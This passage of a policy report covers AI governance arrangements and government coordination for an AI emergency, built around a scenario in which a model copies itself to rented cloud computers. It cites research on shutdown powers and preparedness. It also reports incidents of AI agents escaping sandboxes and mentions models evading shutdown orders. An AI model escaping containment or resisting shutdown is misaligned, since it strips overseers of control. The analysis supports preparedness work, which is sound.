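India's AI governance guidelines, which its electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, divide the work more explicitly. An AI Governance Group coordinates policy across ministries, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises it, and an AI Safety Institute does research and testing. Ministries and sector regulators still enforce the law in their own fields. The advantage is that the institute has an obvious place to take its test results, the AI Governance Group. The group must then persuade whichever ministry or regulator has the power to act.

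The table compares these arrangements. Most of the funding entries are again inferences from who normally pays.

| Arrangement | Authority over other agencies | Money | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | None, it advises | A$29.4 million over four years for its own work | Its head for the advice, regulators for any action |
| Australia's Office of AI | Whatever the prime minister lends it | Departments pay for their own AI work | The prime minister, politically |
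| Britain's AI Taskforce | Backing from the prime minister | Departments pay for most delivery | Shared between its chair, the AI minister and the cabinet secretary |
| TRAINS Taskforce | None beyond each member's own agency | Member agencies | Each member, to its own agency |
| Super Intelligence Force | Backing from the president | Companies pay for their own auditors | Jay Clayton |
| India's AI Governance Group | Coordination, with enforcement left to others | Ministries pay for their own work | The group collectively |

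### From a test result to action

If an institute's tests show that a new model can break into the kind of server Services Australia uses, the agencies that run such servers need a warning and money to fix them, and someone may have to make the developer restrict the model. How much of this happens depends partly on whether the institute is a technical body serving all agencies, a committee of agencies or a regulator.

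A technical body can gather scarce experts in one place and offer the same findings to everyone. It needs access to the model, preferably before release, which companies often grant voluntarily. The Australian committee's proposal to make early access a condition of training models in the country would put security agencies' access on a firmer basis. The technical body also needs a named official in each agency who must, by a deadline, either act on a serious finding or explain why not. Otherwise agencies can ignore the body, as departments apparently could ignore South Australia's Health in All Policies unit.

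A committee of agencies brings the result directly to people from the bodies that can act on it. A cybersecurity agency's representative who is senior enough to commit the agency could start work on the servers that day. The committee therefore needs senior members who attend, a person above it who can settle disagreements, and money its members can move at short notice.

A regulator could order OpenAI to restrict the model and fine the company for refusing. The regulator would need a statute that allows this, and enough technical staff to defend its decision against a company that knows the model far better. Other agencies would still have to repair the Medicare portal's servers.

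Companies may share less information with a body that can fine them, which is a reason to keep testing separate from enforcement. Australia's review recommended exploring legal protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. But if the government keeps its AI Safety Institute apart from the new regulator, the two will have to agree on when a worrying test result becomes an enforcement matter.

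The new regulator's responsibilities will also need to be separated from those of existing regulators. The obligations the government is considering for AI companies include security controls, independent evaluation of models and rapid notification of incidents. This suggests that the new regulator would supervise developers, while existing regulators would supervise how people use AI in medicine, banking and other fields. With the chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines, the fault might lie in the model, in how a health company used it, or in both, and two regulators would have to decide which should act first.

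## How governments would coordinate in an AI emergency

Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the model copies itself to rented cloud computers. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case to ask who would detect the escape, which agency would be responsible for the response, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. They leave these questions open. Britain is a good test case because its government has published how it expects departments to share the work in an emergency.

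### An escaped model, step by step

The developer would probably notice an AI emergency first, perhaps from unexplained network traffic, or the cloud provider might see a strange new customer using a lot of computing power. Officials would depend on one of these companies to tell them, and the company might delay because it is unsure what has happened or hopes to fix the problem quietly. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Britain has no AI-specific legislation, according to the House of Lords Library.

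Within a few weeks of each other in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI, a legal research organisation. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment) and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) praises the British institute for its detailed report on what its agents did during routine cyber testing. But being told on the day is much more useful to a government than a frank report afterwards. In the Medicare case, Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach about three months after it happened.

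The second handover is from whoever receives the warning to whoever is responsible for dealing with it. Britain assigns each risk in its classified National Security Risk Assessment to a lead department. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the country's risk register lists AI as a chronic risk, which builds up over years, rather than an acute one. It is therefore unclear who would be responsible for an escaped model. The AI Security Institute would understand the model best, but its job is testing. The National Cyber Security Centre would have reason to lead if the model was breaking into other systems, and so would the police if an employee had helped it escape. Each could reasonably assume that another was in charge.

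The owner would then need outside help. The developer knows how the model behaves, the cloud provider knows which machines it is on, and a foreign government may have jurisdiction over those machines. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand. If officials do the same after a model escapes, they could spend the first day finding the right contacts and asking lawyers what they may share. Consulting too widely would also be a mistake, because a model that has copied itself once may do so again in the meantime.

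Finally, someone has to switch the model off. An order to the developer might achieve nothing, because the copy is running on another company's computers. The government needs the power to order the cloud provider to shut the copy down, and if the computers are abroad, it needs another government to use a similar power. Technical staff then have to check for other copies. If nobody has that job, ministers could declare the emergency over too early.

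Legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed shutdown powers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, it would let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency". The power would cover the rented computers if they were in Britain. But shutting down a whole data centre would also cut off its other customers, which might include hospitals and banks, so officials would need to know which machines to target. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported the proposal and that the government had not endorsed it.

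The American bill is clearer about who decides. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan proposal from July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. The companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, the homeland security secretary would decide when to intervene, in consultation with the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary. That would settle in advance much of what British officials would have to work out during an emergency. The triggers include at least 10 deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, a model trying to evade shutdown orders, and other loss-of-control scenarios, so the secretary could presumably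 act on an escape before anyone was hurt. An order to the AI company would not deal with a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

### Plans, powers and rehearsals

Researchers were calling for such preparations well before the incidents of 2026. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they wrote a plausible scenario and looked for points where the government would miss the threat or be unable to act.

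In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to speed up its own AI research about tenfold. Its safety team fears the model will soon be able to hack its way out and copy itself to a remote data centre. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Several of the study's ten recommendations would have the government regularly interview employees of leading AI companies, staff a hotline with people who could recognise an AI emergency, and place auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors at power plants. A dedicated unit would coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The government would also write plans with explicit triggers, rehearse them regularly, and clarify each department's responsibilities. Wasil and colleagues noted that the National Preparedness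 Report, the US federal government's review of its readiness for disasters, omitted AI risk. In October 2026, Australia's parliamentary committee on AI proposed something similar to the study's idea of placing outsiders in AI companies.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, put more weight on legal powers in *Preparing for AI security incidents* (September 2025). The centre modelled its framework, which Gevao summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, on Britain's approach to biological security. The government would obtain information about threats, ensure that it and companies manage the known ones, rehearse a response with AI companies, and hold strong powers to direct those companies in a crisis. These powers would let it demand information, give companies instructions and, if necessary, restrict access to models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

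The report contains 34 proposals, according to TIME. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told the magazine that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might pull levers in a crisis and find them "not really attached to anything". He presents emergency preparedness as a way to cope if governments fail to restrict dangerous models beforehand. That makes preparedness easier to accept for a government that wants to avoid a fight with American technology companies. But an emergency power is only useful if somebody notices the emergency in time, so the reporting duty matters about as much as the power to shut a model down.

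RAND, an American research organisation, has approached the problem through planning and exercises. *The case for AI loss of control response planning* (October 2025), by Boudreaux and three colleagues, argues for response plans and outlines how to start one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an earlier RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also recommends that governments strengthen the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This matters in the worked case because a model needs its weights to copy itself.

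*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council Principals Committee had to recommend a US response to an AI crisis. The real committee brings together the heads of the main security departments. Such an exercise can show how senior officials weigh their options, but by the time they meet, much of what could go wrong with an escaped model has already happened. A useful drill would start earlier, with a junior employee at a cloud company noticing something odd on a Sunday.

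Companies need plans that fit together too. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to the same scenarios. Each would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had committed. The registry's staff could then spot conflicts, such as a developer expecting a cloud provider to suspend an account within an hour when the provider plans to wait for a court order.

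Public health and nuclear safety offer precedents for assigning these duties early. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an incident. Mengesha expects AI companies to resist, because a published trigger limits their freedom to decide later. The registry would therefore reward good plans, for instance with access to public computing resources, and could require companies to post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

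Few governments seem to have much in place for coordinating in an AI emergency. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information available by the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30 per cent) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and in cross-border exercises. Public information can miss classified plans, so some countries may be better prepared than they look, although a classified plan is of little help to a cloud company that needs to know whom to call.

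### Which capabilities a government would need

To prepare for an AI emergency without first predicting which one will happen, Mengesha and colleagues start with a library of varied scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. The library covers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class, they varied three either-or features, which gives eight possible combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself.

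In one assessment method, each response capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a deployed model. With 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, a complete assessment would cover 1,820 pairs. For each pair, raters first answer yes or no to whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score from 1 to 3 how effective the capability would be and how much harm using it would cause.

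A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability counts in a scenario if it is needed, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects. Under a stricter rule, it counts only if it is decisive (a score of 3 for effectiveness) and has no severe side effects.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most scoring rules. But under the rule that counted only decisive capabilities, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, or about one of the 28 scenarios, while the score for containing a deployed model rose to 0.32, or about nine scenarios. This means that bringing the right agencies together helps in most emergencies, though it almost never ends them.

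Coordinators need authority in an AI emergency. In the worked case, a well-run meeting could identify the cloud provider within an hour, but the model would keep running until someone shut it off. Coordinators' lack of authority has been a weakness of the whole-of-government approach since the Indigenous Coordination Centres, and in an emergency they would have much less time to persuade anyone.

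The pilot also suggests that partial preparation may be of little use. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them. If a government had all 12, and each worked 90 per cent of the time and failed independently of the others, all 12 would work together only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). This figure is only an illustration, since real failures would often share a cause, such as a missing law. But it shows how a response could fail even if each capability were fairly reliable.

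In loss-of-control scenarios, the gap between the capabilities needed and those a government could improvise was 62 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for cyberattacks and 38 per cent for biological attacks. This is probably because countries already have cybersecurity centres and public health agencies but little practice in containing an escaped AI.

All these numbers are uncertain. The research team rated its own scenarios, and two ratings per capability are too few to show whether other experts would agree. No state has handled most of these emergencies, so the ratings are informed guesses. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, the team chose the more severe, which probably makes demanding responses look more necessary. Including the other 52 capabilities could change the ranking, though it could only increase the number of capabilities a scenario needs.

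One of the rating rules also inflates the scores for coordination. Raters assumed that any capability needed to follow up a measure was already in place. Mobilising institutions therefore scored well partly because raters assumed that somebody could then contain the model. In a country where nobody has that power, mobilising institutions would be worth less. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the specific ranking as tentative, and the method is more valuable at this stage than the results. A government could repeat the exercise with its own officials and a larger panel of experts, then check which of the assumed capabilities it has.

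### Should one department lead?

Mengesha and colleagues recommend two steps that governments could take now with few resources. One is to check their existing contacts with AI companies, cloud providers and allied regulators. The other is to name a lead institution, and where possible a particular office within it, for each class of crisis. Naming a lead institution looks like the lead-department model, which a major public inquiry had recently told Britain to abandon for its largest emergencies.

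The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, found that the lead-department model is "fundamentally unsuited" to preparing for emergencies that affect the whole system, because a single department has limited ability to coordinate and direct policy across government (summarised in NHS Providers, 2024). The health department had been the lead department for pandemics in England, but it does not run schools or borders, which a pandemic can close. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that "too much was asked" of the department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

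The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended abolishing the lead government department model for whole-system emergencies and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The Cabinet Office would monitor other departments' preparations, help them correct problems and take unresolved issues to a committee of ministers.

In their January 2025 reply to the first Covid Inquiry report, ministers refused to abolish the lead department model (UK Government, 2025). They argued that lead departments provide a clear line of accountability, understand their sectors best and have the relationships needed to act. They agreed to give the Cabinet Office a larger role alongside them. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* treated this as a rejection, although the government had said that it "broadly agrees" with the inquiry.

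The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan, published in July 2025, shows how the compromise should work in a national power cut. The energy department would work with the system operator to restore electricity, while health, education and other departments dealt with the effects on their own sectors. The Cabinet Office would coordinate resources, brief ministers, organise their decisions and send emergency alerts to the public. Planning documents now include thresholds for when the Cabinet Office takes over, and it co-chairs boards on several catastrophic risks with the lead departments. Lead departments will also have to explain in their annual reports how they are managing their risks.

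These changes go further on responding to emergencies than on preparing for them. The inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparation, but under the plan the lead department is still responsible for the risk and the Cabinet Office supports its planning. If a department neglects a risk for years, the Cabinet Office may have to take over a response that nobody has properly prepared.

*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, describes further changes at the centre of government. In 2025, the government merged its long-term resilience staff with its crisis managers in a new COBR Directorate, named after the rooms where ministers meet in emergencies. It assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. It also piloted independent panels to examine its plans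 for the most serious emergencies. The government kept the lead-department model. The report discusses AI among longer-term challenges such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and threats to jobs. Mengesha and colleagues think the capabilities assessment would be the natural place to plan for acute AI emergencies, but found that no body was responsible for working out what AI would require across departments.

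The pilot's recommendation and the inquiry's criticism are compatible, because a lead institution does not have to be a line department. Britain could make the Cabinet Office the lead for any AI emergency that affects the whole system, and name a technical body to advise it. The AI Security Institute's move into the Cabinet Office in July 2026 makes this easier, because the central coordinators and many of the government's AI experts now work in the same department. But if the escaped model came from one of the institute's own tests, someone else would need to run the investigation.

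Deciding who leads is harder before anyone knows what kind of emergency it is. Mengesha's earlier paper gives the example of a model that has copied itself elsewhere but has not managed to improve itself, and calls this an ambiguous state. The escape might begin as a minor security breach and become a national emergency within days. If the government assigns a lead to each type of crisis, officials could lose time arguing about which type they face. Under the British arrangements, the prime minister still decides whether to move to a centrally led response.

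A single office in the Cabinet Office could help by receiving every serious AI incident report and staying responsible for each case until another body had accepted a formal handover. The office would need to hand most cases on quickly, or minor incidents would overwhelm it. It would also need a legal power to have a copied model shut down while ministers were still deciding who should lead.
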